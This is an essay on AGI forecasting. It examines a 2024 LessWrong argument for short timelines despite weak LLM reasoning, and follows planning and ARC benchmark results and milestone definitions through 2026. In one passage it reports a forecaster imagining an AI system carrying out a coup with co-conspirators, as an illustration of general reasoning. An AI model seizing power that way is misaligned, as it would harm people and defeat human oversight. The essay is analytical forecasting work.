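# Short AGI timelines despite weak reasoning in large language models: the arguments and how they have fared

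## The 2024 forecast and the question it raised

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do virtually all the cognitive work a capable human can, including work of a new kind. People disagree widely about when it will arrive, and much of the disagreement is about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Those who expect AGI soon have mostly argued that LLMs already reason fairly well and will reason better as they grow, while those who think LLMs reason badly have mostly expected a long wait. In 2024, some people held the less common view that LLMs reason badly but AGI may still be only a few years away.

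In 2024, a short comment on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many people concerned about AI risk write, predicted AGI soon despite the weak reasoning of large language models. Its author expected "real" AGI in roughly 1 to 15 years and a lesser "quasi-AGI" in 2 to 6, and gave five reasons. The comment raised a question that remained relevant after the discussion ended: what can justify a short forecast if we assume that the most advanced AI systems of the day are not most of the way to AGI?

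### Basic terms

An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it to predict the next word or word fragment in a passage. An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the correct prediction more likely, using a large share of everything people have written. The trained network can then continue a question with an answer. Developers now usually train the network further by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and connect it to tools such as an interpreter for running code.

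Almost all LLMs use the transformer, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer relates each word to the words before it, and in training it can process a whole passage at once instead of word by word. Processing text this way suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, and it made much larger models practical.

Scaling means improving models by using more computing power ("compute"), data and parameters. These inputs have grown so fast that people count the growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

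In this debate, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The most informative timelines are probability distributions, which give the chance of reaching that level by 2027, by 2030, and so on. A range of years alone doesn't show how likely each part of the range is, or how likely the event is to fall outside it. The stated level matters as much as the date, because authors differ on how capable AI must be to count as AGI.

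### The dispute of June 2024

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published a 165-page essay, "Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead". OpenAI had fired him that April, and he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay, as The New Atlantis recounts in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

He forecast by extending trends. In the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he likened OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 to a preschooler and told readers who kept finding AI progress surprising to start counting orders of magnitude. According to the abstract for his seminar at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Situational Awareness* (2024), training compute grew by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of roughly 3.2) a year, and better algorithms added about another half. Together these come to about a tenfold gain each year, or ten-thousandfold over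 four years. To this he added "unhobbling", which meant removing obvious handicaps, such as by turning a chatbot into an agent that can use tools and carry out tasks. Four years of such gains had led from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he put at the level of a smart high-school student. He expected another jump of that size and found AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant a "drop-in remote worker" able to do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. If such systems then automated AI research, he argued, progress would become self-reinforcing.

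The argument assumes both that compute will grow and that the extra compute will keep producing the particular abilities that research requires. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the widely used deep-learning library Keras, denied the second assumption. In the same month, he and Mike Knoop launched a $1 million prize built around ARC, a set of visual puzzles that smart people find reasonably easy and that LLMs of the time mostly failed. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, he said that people who saw intelligence in LLMs were "confusing skill and intelligence". He argued that an LLM has seen so many problems in training that it can match a new question to an old pattern, which looks like reasoning but fails on problems unlike any in the training data. In his view, more scale would add patterns without fixing this weakness.

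The pseudonymous LessWrong author eggsyntax (2024) argued in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, posted on 24 June, that the plausibility of short timelines depends heavily on which of the two men is right. The post defines general reasoning as the ability to think carefully and precisely, step by step, including in novel situations. Eggsyntax finds it hard to imagine an AI system carrying out a coup if it cannot schedule a meeting with its co-conspirators. The post considers whether LLMs really lack this ability or the tests mislead, whether scaling will supply it if they do lack it, and, if scaling will not, whether "scaffolding" (software around the model that gives it goals, memory and tools) can make up the difference. If the defect is real and neither scaling nor scaffolding fixes it, eggsyntax concludes, the world is "at least one significant breakthrough away" from dangerous AGI.

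The post's author did not side firmly with either man, and put the chance that the existing architecture, with scaffolding and tools, would become able to do original AI research at 65%, with high uncertainty. In the discussion below the post, eggsyntax argued that if LLMs cannot reason generally, at least one breakthrough "of unknown difficulty" remains, so forecasters cannot simply extrapolate from LLM progress. That would undercut Aschenbrenner's argument for an early date, but it would not by itself support a late one, because the breakthrough might take about a year or several decades.

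### The comment and its argument

The LessWrong user DPiepgrass took up this opening in a comment on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*. The attribution comes from the site's listing, *All of DPiepgrass's Comments + Replies*.

DPiepgrass began from a low opinion of LLMs. The comment argued that they learn much as a struggling student does, by absorbing patterns instead of first building an explicit picture of how the subject works. Enough patterns add up to an implicit picture, but this takes far more data, and the student ends up less able than an equally experienced one who understood the material. A model may correctly recite a textbook definition and then fail to apply it to the next question. DPiepgrass thought LLMs perform as well as they do because their unlimited attention, great speed and enormous training set compensate for this way of learning.

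More work of the same kind would therefore lead to quasi-AGI, a competent digital assistant that can do some AI research alone but probably cannot originate groundbreaking ideas. Real AGI would need a second breakthrough as large as the transformer itself, or a pair of ideas that together amount to one. And yet, wrote DPiepgrass, "my AGI timelines are still kinda short". Set out in order, the argument goes like this:

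Premise. LLMs reason poorly, and without a breakthrough further tweaking of them leads only to quasi-AGI.

1. A great deal of money is going into the field.
2. Only one researcher needs to find the missing idea.
3. Researchers share much of their work publicly.
4. There should be many ways to build AGI.
5. Quasi-AGI, if it comes first, might help to create real AGI.

Conclusion. Real AGI will arrive in roughly 1 to 15 years, and quasi-AGI in 2 to 6.

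Each reason makes an early discovery more likely, but none implies a specific number of years, so the bounds of 1 and 15 years rest on the commenter's judgement. Counted from 2024, the range for AGI is 2025 to 2039, and the range for quasi-AGI is 2026 to 2030. The AGI range starts earlier because DPiepgrass allowed for the possibility that somebody finds the missing idea before the gradual improvement of LLMs has produced a good assistant, which is also why the fifth reason is conditional.

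DPiepgrass also thought that people such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wildly overestimated the compute that AGI requires, and called this a corollary of the low opinion of LLMs. The reasoning seems to be that if LLMs need so much data and hardware because they learn inefficiently, a system that learned properly would need much less. The hardware for AGI might then already exist, and the date of its arrival would depend on when someone has the right idea. On this view, the poor reasoning of LLMs is a reason to expect that AGI could come suddenly, which DPiepgrass saw as a large part of the danger.

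This is one person's informal forecast, made without a statistical model, and its author mentioned in a footnote that they did not follow machine-learning research. It deserves attention because it concisely states reasons that many people share, several of which appear independently elsewhere in the same thread. Seth Herd, another commenter under eggsyntax's post, agreed that the weaknesses of LLMs lengthen expected timelines, though not by enough to rule out very short ones. He suspected that the path to AGI is "disjunctive", meaning that any of several approaches might work, which is close to the fourth reason. Jan Kulveit thought the weaknesses mostly widen the uncertainty. He pointed out that if LLMs lack some essential ingredient, smaller systems that have it could compete with them, and powerful AI might arrive sooner than Aschenbrenner's trend lines imply.

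Nathan Helm-Burger gave a version of the fifth reason. He thought the most probable path was that LLMs would become good enough to automate the search for better algorithms, someone would use them to find a design dramatically better than the transformer, and a model built on that design would repeat the search until the result was AGI. A user called ChosunOne objected that LLMs are good at retrieving ideas but terrible at suggesting them, so they would be bad at this search. The objection also applies to DPiepgrass, because the worse LLMs reason, the less we can expect their successors to help find what LLMs lack.

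### How it differs from the usual inference

Most writers who doubted LLMs concluded that AGI was far off. Six months before the June dispute, the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel (2023), wrote in *Will scaling work* that if scaling keeps working, there is reason to expect AI that can automate most cognitive labour by 2040 or much sooner. If it fails, he wrote, the path to AGI "seems much longer and more intractable". *On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that AGI depends on deep scientific discoveries, that nothing indicates they are near, and that they could easily take many decades. Another post on that forum, *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, reports that a majority of AI experts appear to share Chollet's scepticism about LLMs.

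DPiepgrass agreed with these sceptics about the models and about the need for a breakthrough, but disagreed about how long one takes when a rich and crowded field is looking for it. A sceptic who expects decades treats the missing discovery as a matter of basic science, which more money and researchers may do little to speed up. DPiepgrass treated it as something close to a search problem, in which the discovery comes sooner when there are more searchers, more shared clues and more acceptable answers. All five reasons depend on that view. Someone who rejects it can accept all five as facts about the AI industry and still expect to wait until the second half of the century.

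### The reply, and what would prove the forecast wrong

Helm-Burger also answered DPiepgrass directly. He agreed that LLMs were "actually kinda dumb underneath", but said that each generation was a little less so, and that being bad is quite different from being bad but improving quickly. Based on his own use of the models for programming, he ranked them from worst to best as an early GitHub Copilot, the first GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He found only the last even occasionally worth the effort. He was fairly confident that the generation of GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 would impress him and be of real use in improving AI. He had seen less steady progress in the models' ability to combine separately learned facts when a question comes from an unexpected direction. Still, coding assistants were already speeding up his work, so he thought that AI could begin to accelerate AI research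 well before it reasoned like a human.

DPiepgrass had trouble finding a difference between the two positions, and Helm-Burger agreed that they were close, but they differ in a way that matters for judging the forecast later. DPiepgrass described a level of ability and expected a new idea to raise it, while Helm-Burger described how fast ability was changing. If that rate holds, the premise will stop being true without another breakthrough comparable to the transformer. AGI could then arrive within the predicted years by a route that the prediction had ruled out. eggsyntax, who wrote the original post, moved toward this view. On the page that introduces the later series *General Reasoning in LLMs*, eggsyntax reported seeing no fundamental limitation in the architecture and being 80% confident that LLMs will reach AGI if progress continues as expected. AGI there meant the ability to do most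 cognitive tasks as well as most humans.

In a postscript, DPiepgrass considered how the forecast might instead be too short, with AGI taking more than 15 years. One possible cause was a major fall in investment. This could happen because of copyright lawsuits, since AI companies had probably built their models on pirated material, or because investors lost patience if nobody made LLMs more reliable. In another comment, DPiepgrass took up Chollet's complaint that LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room", suggesting that if they crowd out other research, progress may slow enough for enthusiasm and investment to decline for a time.

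The other possible cause was bad management. DPiepgrass had assumed that the brightest minds in AI were working on AGI, but now wondered whether companies were paying enormous salaries to ordinary engineers who happened to have the right skills. Executives might also pass over promising research because its results were uncertain or more than a year away, or because it did not need a supercomputer or build on transformers. DPiepgrass cited Microsoft's developer tools as an example, since they had improved greatly but still had fixable faults that were two decades old. Both causes are failures of effort, either too little money or money badly spent. The postscript does not mention that the missing idea may be very hard to find, which is the explanation a more conventional sceptic would give first.

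## What language models could not reason about, and what has changed

The 2024 forecast rests on the premise that LLMs reason badly. By June 2024, researchers had supported this premise by finding puzzles that most adults can solve but the best models of the day mostly could not. The leading models have since solved nearly all of them, so anyone who still holds the premise in late 2026 needs other evidence for it.

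### What counts as general reasoning

The definition eggsyntax gave requires both careful, step-by-step thinking and the ability to do it in unfamiliar situations. A pocket calculator has only the careful steps, because it does long division without error but can't do anything its designers didn't build in.

General reasoning is easy to confuse with knowledge, the facts and methods a system can recall. A system with enough knowledge can answer a hard exam question by recalling a similar one, and LLMs are trained on so much text that an outsider can rarely tell whether this has happened. Reasoning also differs from reliability, which is how often a system succeeds at something it is able to do, and from agency, which is the ability to pursue a goal through a long series of actions and fix what goes wrong along the way. A chess problem tests reasoning, while running a shop for a month also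 tests agency.

People are not fully general reasoners either. Eggsyntax points out that seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe has simple rules, but hardly anyone could play it in their head. In the comments on a follow-up post, *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), eggsyntax tried a stricter definition, under which a general reasoner can use deduction, induction and inference to the best explanation in any domain, with almost no errors, and can use them to build a consistent internal model of the subject. A commenter objected that people make many errors and get by because they can often tell when they are right.

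### Three tests that the models of 2024 failed

Blocksworld is a classic exercise in AI planning. Blocks sit on a table or on top of one another, and the solver must list the moves that turn one arrangement into another, lifting only blocks that have nothing on them. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 of these problems, each with three to five blocks, and checked its plans with software. GPT-4 solved 210 problems, or 35%. Of 50 people who each tried one problem, 39 succeeded.

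Valmeekam and colleagues then renamed the actions and conditions without changing the logic, so that "pickup" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". A conventional planning program works just as well on the renamed version. GPT-4 solved 1 of 600 problems, and none when random strings replaced the names. The researchers concluded that its earlier successes probably came from matching patterns, because renaming should not affect a system that reasons.

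The study doesn't fully support that inference, because its 50 human participants attempted only the ordinary version, not the renamed one. eggsyntax objected that the new names conflict with normal English usage, which LLMs know best, and that a person would find the random strings nearly incomprehensible. But the same research group had also tried including a translation back into ordinary words in the prompt, and *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that GPT-4 still scored only 10%. The odd vocabulary therefore explains only part of the failure.

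*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) tested the kind of planning a personal assistant does, with all the necessary facts, such as flight connections, given in the prompt. In one example, a traveller has 14 days to spend 7 in Reykjavik, 4 in London and 5 in Bucharest, and must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The only direct flights are between London and each of the other two cities. The stays add up to 16 days because a travel day counts for both cities, and the only order that fits is Reykjavik, London, Bucharest.

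Gemini 1.5 Pro solved the most trips, 34.8%. Accuracy fell sharply on longer trips, and every model solved fewer than 5% of those with ten cities. The top score was 47% for arranging to meet friends around a city and 48.9% for finding a free slot in several people's calendars. Asking the models to check and correct their own plans made the results worse.

This is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence. eggsyntax soon added a warning that a commenter had found quite a few errors in the paper. The scoring also counted a plan as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly, which is fair only when a problem has a single solution.

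The ARC puzzles, which François Chollet published in 2019, directly test the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid in at most two attempts. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the rules use only ideas that young children have, such as objects, simple shapes and counting. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private test set. On a similar set that outside models could take, GPT-4o scored 5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14%. The competition's grand prize required 85%.

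Software around the model raised scores a lot. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the puzzle's examples, which raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43%. The best entry in the 2024 competition adjusted a model's parameters on each puzzle's examples before answering, and reached 55.5%. Chollet and colleagues took this to confirm that a model has to adapt to a new task while working on it, which LLMs with fixed parameters did not do. They estimated that Greenblatt's method would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%, and would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles.

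### The struggling student

DPiepgrass compared LLMs to struggling students to try to explain failures like these. On this account, a good student uses an explicit model of the subject to make up practice examples until the knowledge becomes automatic. A student who only absorbs patterns cannot do this, but may still end up with a world model, an internal representation of how things work that allows prediction. Because that model is implicit, the student cannot examine it or reliably put it into words.

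LLMs' inability to invent their own exercises or choose what to study would help explain why they need so much training data, because they have to get every pattern from outside. DPiepgrass suspected that researchers who reported finding world models inside LLMs were seeing more order in the tangled connections than was there.

A reply in the thread conceded that some researchers had made that mistake, but gave Othello-GPT as a clear counterexample. Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It never saw a board or the rules, yet researchers could read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to change a disc's colour, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. The network was therefore using its representation of the board, and Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings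 of neural networks, later showed that this representation has a simple form. The experiment shows that implicit models are not always illusory. It doesn't answer the complaint about data, because the network needed millions of games to learn what a child can learn in an afternoon.

The same respondent doubted that explicit models matter as much as DPiepgrass believed. Most people speak their native language fluently without being able to state its grammar, and linguists, who can state it, don't speak noticeably better in daily life. If so much human skill is implicit, being implicit cannot be what makes LLMs weak. The respondent did concede that explicit models help with long chains of justified steps. This is a large concession because careful steps are half of what general reasoning means here.

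### How small errors add up

Another explanation was that the models could reason but made mistakes too often. eggsyntax credits it to the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, who gave it in a conversation with Dwarkesh Patel. Suppose a task takes *n* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the model succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% per step, it completes a 15-step task 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46% of the time.

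To succeed 90% of the time on a 15-step task, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time would have to raise that to 0.9^(1/15) ≈ 99.3%, cutting its error rate from 5% to 0.7%. It could get the same result by catching and repairing 86% of its mistakes. On this view, ordinary improvement would be enough to turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

The explanation fits some of the evidence, such as the steep fall in scores as trips grew longer, but it does not fit the results for the renamed blocks, because those puzzles have exactly as many steps as the ordinary ones. If a typical plan has eight steps, GPT-4's 35% success rate on the ordinary version implies about 88% reliability per step, while 1 success in 600 on the renamed version implies about 45%. The unfamiliar names somehow made each step much harder, so in 2024 the models struggled with novelty as well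 as accuracy.

### What happened to the evidence

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Valmeekam and colleagues had test results within about a week. The model solved 97.8% of the 600 ordinary block problems, while the best earlier LLM had solved 62.6%. It solved 52.8% of the renamed problems, on which no earlier LLM had reached 5%, and 37.3% when the new names were random strings.

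The researchers, long-standing critics of the idea that LLMs can plan, stressed o1-preview's remaining weaknesses. It solved 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 moves. Given 100 problems with no solution, it recognised 27 as unsolvable and produced a full but impossible plan for 54. It cost about $42 per 100 problems, against 44 cents for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The conventional planner Fast Downward solved all the original problems in about a quarter of a second each.

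The result on larger problems is also worse than the reliability formula predicts. If the success rate for eight steps is 97.8%, a 30-step plan should succeed about 92% of the time. The researchers thought OpenAI might be limiting how long this early version could reason, which would have lowered its scores.

Later models overcame the limit on plan length. Corrêa and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new planning tasks so that no model could have seen them in training. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best conventional planner solved 234. GPT-3.5 had solved none. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), the same group found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could produce valid plans for as many as 477 blocks, and that some valid plans on their tasks ran to 1,194 steps. To have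 a 50% chance of finishing a plan that long, a model can average no more than about one uncorrected mistake per 1,700 steps.

In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), a study of planning for robots, GPT-5.2 solved all 48 block problems in a set chosen to be very complex, while the planning program Fast Downward solved 13 within the five-minute limit. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash have saturated the scheduling test, although the smaller GPT-5-mini solved 88% of the calendar problems and only 2% of the trip-planning problems.

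Models took longer to do well on ARC. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the competition, measured o1-preview at 21.2% on the public puzzles, up from 9% for GPT-4o but level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not reason at length. By late 2025 Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed the 85% mark. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, reports that it scored 96%, at about $7 a puzzle. OpenAI's o3 had cost around $4,500 a puzzle a year earlier.

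Looking back after 18 months, eggsyntax wrote that essentially all the sceptical evidence that had seemed most compelling "no longer held for frontier models four months later". That is fair for the ordinary block puzzles but overstates the progress on ARC, where models alone still scored about 21% in November 2024. By then, though, the stronger claim that LLMs could not do such things at all had failed.

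The original post also listed probabilities, and eggsyntax revised them in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*, so we can check them.

| Prediction | June 2024 | November 2024 | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs keep improving on block puzzles and ARC as they scale | 75% | 100% | Happened |
| LLMs alone reach 85% on ARC before hybrids such as Greenblatt's | 10% | 20% | Happened, if reasoning models count as LLMs alone |
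| The GPT-5 generation, with Python and a loop, reaches 85% | 60% | 75% | Happened (GPT-5.2 Pro, 90.5%) |
| The GPT-6 generation, with the same help, reaches 85% | 75% | 90% | Happened (GPT-6.2, 98.5%) |
| The current architecture, with tools, can do original AI research | 65% | 80% | Too vague to score, as eggsyntax admitted |

A standard way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores zero, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The first four June estimates score 0.27, slightly worse than that, and about three-quarters of the total comes from the 10% estimate. Three of the four predictions concern the same 85% mark, so the score is weak evidence of eggsyntax's general skill as a forecaster. It is more informative that every estimate was too low, even though eggsyntax took LLM progress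 more seriously than DPiepgrass did.

The improvement came from a new training method. *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate in which the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues against confident short forecasts, describes how it works. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and further training reinforces the chains of reasoning that worked. In DPiepgrass's analogy, the struggling student had begun to do exercises. Developers kept the transformer, the basic design that many sceptics thought would have to be replaced.

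### A proof that nobody had written

All of these tests use problems that people already knew how to solve. Open problems in mathematics are a harder test of novelty, because no training text contains the answer. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved longstanding open problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture.

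The conjecture dates from the 1970s and concerns networks of points connected by lines. According to the conjecture, in any network where no single line is the only link between two parts, one can choose closed loops that together pass along every line exactly twice. This is easy to check for a small network, but a proof has to cover every possible network.

A result like this meets both parts of the definition of general reasoning. The problem was new in the relevant sense, because specialists had not settled it in decades of work, and a proof fails if any necessary step is wrong. Some sceptics had also said that this kind of result would change their minds. *A Bear Case*, a sceptical forecast on LessWrong, predicted that longer chains of reasoning would not lead to mathematics "being solved", and added that if they did, its other predictions might fail too. Settling some famous conjectures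 falls short of solving mathematics, but it is a large improvement on the failures of 2024.

### Weaknesses still claimed in late 2026

As models mastered the first ARC set, Chollet's organisation released harder ones. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grid format. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two untrained members of the public solved every puzzle in it, while the best entry in the 2025 competition reached 24%. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. That spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%, against a human baseline of 100%, as the blogger ddxgz noted in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*.

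That gap lasted about half a year. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to the AI news site The Decoder. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8% and 97.7%. Smaller systems have also improved. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four competition teams, whose programs can run offline, passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

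ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on whether the model keeps its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scores 62.7% in the standard setup, where it keeps only the notes it selects, and 99.9% when its earlier reasoning is also preserved. Chollet accepts the second kind of setup. The Decoder reports that he rules out software built for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use. That seems right, since human players can also remember their reasoning from earlier moves.

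High scores may still overstate how much models reason like people. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) questions whether models that solve ARC puzzles have grasped the abstractions the puzzles were meant to test. Chollet and colleagues mentioned in 2024 that several large laboratories had started internal projects aimed at ARC, so some of the later gains may reflect deliberate training on this type of puzzle.

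Trick questions are weaker evidence that language models reason poorly. By November 2024, o1-preview and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet had improved a good deal on SimpleBench, a set of such questions, as a commenter noted under *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*. Another commenter pointed out that people do badly on trick questions too. In the Wason task, for example, most people at first choose the wrong cards to turn over to check a simple rule.

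A more serious objection concerns skill outside the range of training. Some people who expect powerful AI within years still say LLMs have vast learned skill but much less ability to handle the unfamiliar. Corrêa and colleagues recently measured this by removing all meaningful names from their planning problems. The models' performance dropped, though Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed level with the strongest conventional planners. GPT-4 had earlier fallen from 35% to almost nothing on renamed problems. The weakness is now much smaller in frontier models but still stark in cheaper ones. ARC Prize lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 89% on the first ARC set, 61.3% on the second and 2.8% on the games.

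Sceptics also say that LLMs do not learn after training. A human employee improves over months on the job, while a deployed model normally keeps the same parameters and loses what it worked out once the record of that work is gone. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), an essay from Dwarkesh Patel's site, argues that AI companies' behaviour shows they expect this to continue. They spend heavily on building particular job skills into models in advance, which would be unnecessary if the models could learn those skills at work. The essay calls it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build AGI.

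ARC-AGI-3 measures part of this ability, since a player has to learn each game while playing it. The best models now do this, but the games are short compared with a job. The jump from 62.7% to 99.9% suggests that much of the difficulty was in keeping track of earlier reasoning, which a longer record can fix. Neither the games nor the mathematical proofs establish whether a longer record can substitute for months of experience.

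Benson-Tilsen raises the deepest remaining objection. He distinguishes ideas that a mind originates from ideas it copies. An originated idea need not be new to the world, since two people can each invent the same thing. He says a child mostly works out the concept of a chair independently and only then attaches the word to it, whereas LLMs take over concepts that people have already formed. He thinks a strong mind depends on many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through an immensely rich search, and that researchers have only a few of them. He infers that LLMs lack these ideas because LLMs do badly on truly novel tasks, need far more data than people, and achieve much less with their knowledge than a person who knew as much would.

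His opponent in the debate agreed that the models of the time had these shortcomings, but thought that further training could remove them. He suggested that LLMs might come to draw every conclusion that follows from existing knowledge, and then add whatever can be inferred from the patterns in it. As a small example of inferring from patterns, a model trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unknown function could already sometimes write the function's code. On how much data LLMs need, he cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers trained transformers to about the level of GPT-2 on roughly as much text as a person encounters. He also admitted that when he asked LLMs to prove new theorems, they tended to give plausible arguments that contained a basic error, usually assuming the conclusion.

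After the 2026 proofs, that last complaint no longer applies to the best models. The proofs also weaken the first item in Benson-Tilsen's evidence, because he grants that a novel idea must be an originated one, and a proof that specialists had sought for decades must contain something novel. He could reply that the proof combines existing methods and introduces no new concept. That would be coherent, but he would be setting a standard well above what most human researchers meet, and conceding a great deal about how fast AI could advance a field whose concepts already exist.

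His other two points still hold. We can't learn from a proof how much data the model needed to become able to write it, and mathematics is unusually well suited to training on checkable answers. The resulting abilities can be uneven, as they are in GPT-5.6 Sol, which settled the cycle double cover conjecture after generations of mathematicians had failed to. It had scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games in the official setup. OpenAI roughly tripled that score by letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories, but it was still well short of ordinary people at learning a simple game.

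## Quasi-AGI and real AGI told apart

In a 2024 comment, DPiepgrass forecast a limited assistant, then a breakthrough, then a general intelligence. A model that proves an old conjecture but struggles with a simple game doesn't fit either the assistant or the general intelligence. The comment describes the assistant in only a few sentences, so it is hard to say what would count as one and whether it arrived on time.

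### The 2024 definitions

DPiepgrass described quasi-AGI, the digital assistant that can do some AI research alone, as a transformer with many conventional programs added around it, such as one that stores its notes or one that sends a faulty answer back for another attempt. In cancer research, for example, DPiepgrass thought it might be good at testing ideas for a cure that were obvious or came from people, but probably wouldn't produce a groundbreaking one.

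Real AGI would combine a transformer with the second breakthrough. It would need fewer additions, presumably because many of those additions make up for a network that learns badly. DPiepgrass didn't specify the breakthrough but thought that ingenuity or luck might lead to systems that reason deliberately from an explicit world model.

The comment also calls quasi-AGI "relatively safe", so its definition combines three criteria: construction, ability and danger. DPiepgrass expected these to go together, but a system can meet some without meeting the others. Developers might keep adding to the same kind of model until it produces original ideas, which would make it quasi-AGI by construction but something more by ability. A system without original ideas can also be dangerous, because competently applying known hacking methods can do great harm. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and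 Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable, the version for everyone, has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations must apply to use Mythos. These restrictions suggest that Anthropic doesn't consider the underlying model harmless.

Quasi-AGI is simplest to define by ability, since the forecast was about what AI would be able to do. The claims about how it would be built and how dangerous it would be are then predictions about such a system, and they can be wrong even if the date is right.

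### Neighbouring milestones

Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker is a more demanding standard than quasi-AGI, because it would have to do an AI researcher's job, which includes deciding what is worth trying.

"Weak AGI" has no settled definition, but people tend to use it for a system roughly as capable as an ordinary person. The term comes up when someone objects that a proposed test for AGI is too hard. For example, no AI system can found a company and build it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without help, but almost no human can either. Ordinary people rarely have groundbreaking ideas, so weak AGI and quasi-AGI are similar.

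The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses milestones that are easier to check. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say the Automated Coder has arrived if the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 the three forecasters' median dates for this ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, and in November the group moved its forecasts earlier. The group's Top-Expert-Dominating AI is much more capable, since it has to match or beat the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, as described in the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), is much better than the best humans at virtually all such tasks.

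Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues have tried to measure AGI with a test that compares general cognitive ability with that of well-educated people, as Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Remote Labor Index*. Results depend heavily on the measure chosen. According to a reader's comment under Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), GPT-5 scored 57–58% on a set of tests covering ten cognitive domains, but only about 24% under a scoring rule that penalises uneven abilities, and 1.7% on a collection of real freelance jobs.

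| Milestone | What the AI must do | Compared with quasi-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | Roughly match an ordinary person at most mental work | Similar |
| Automated Coder | Be worth more to a leading AI company than all its human programmers | Harder in coding, with no requirement elsewhere |
| Drop-in remote worker | Do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer | Harder |
| AGI as Hendrycks scores it | Match a well-educated person across many cognitive abilities | Broader, but tests abilities instead of finished work |
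| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Much harder |

### Three hard cases

Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes before its release, according to Anthropic, yet it fails about 59% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. It exceeds quasi-AGI in originality and may fall short of it in everyday competence. The 2024 definition doesn't account for such a system because it treats originality as the last ability to develop. The system can't be real AGI, which has to cover virtually all cognitive work. Whether it counts as quasi-AGI depends on how much everyday competence an assistant needs, which is still an open question.

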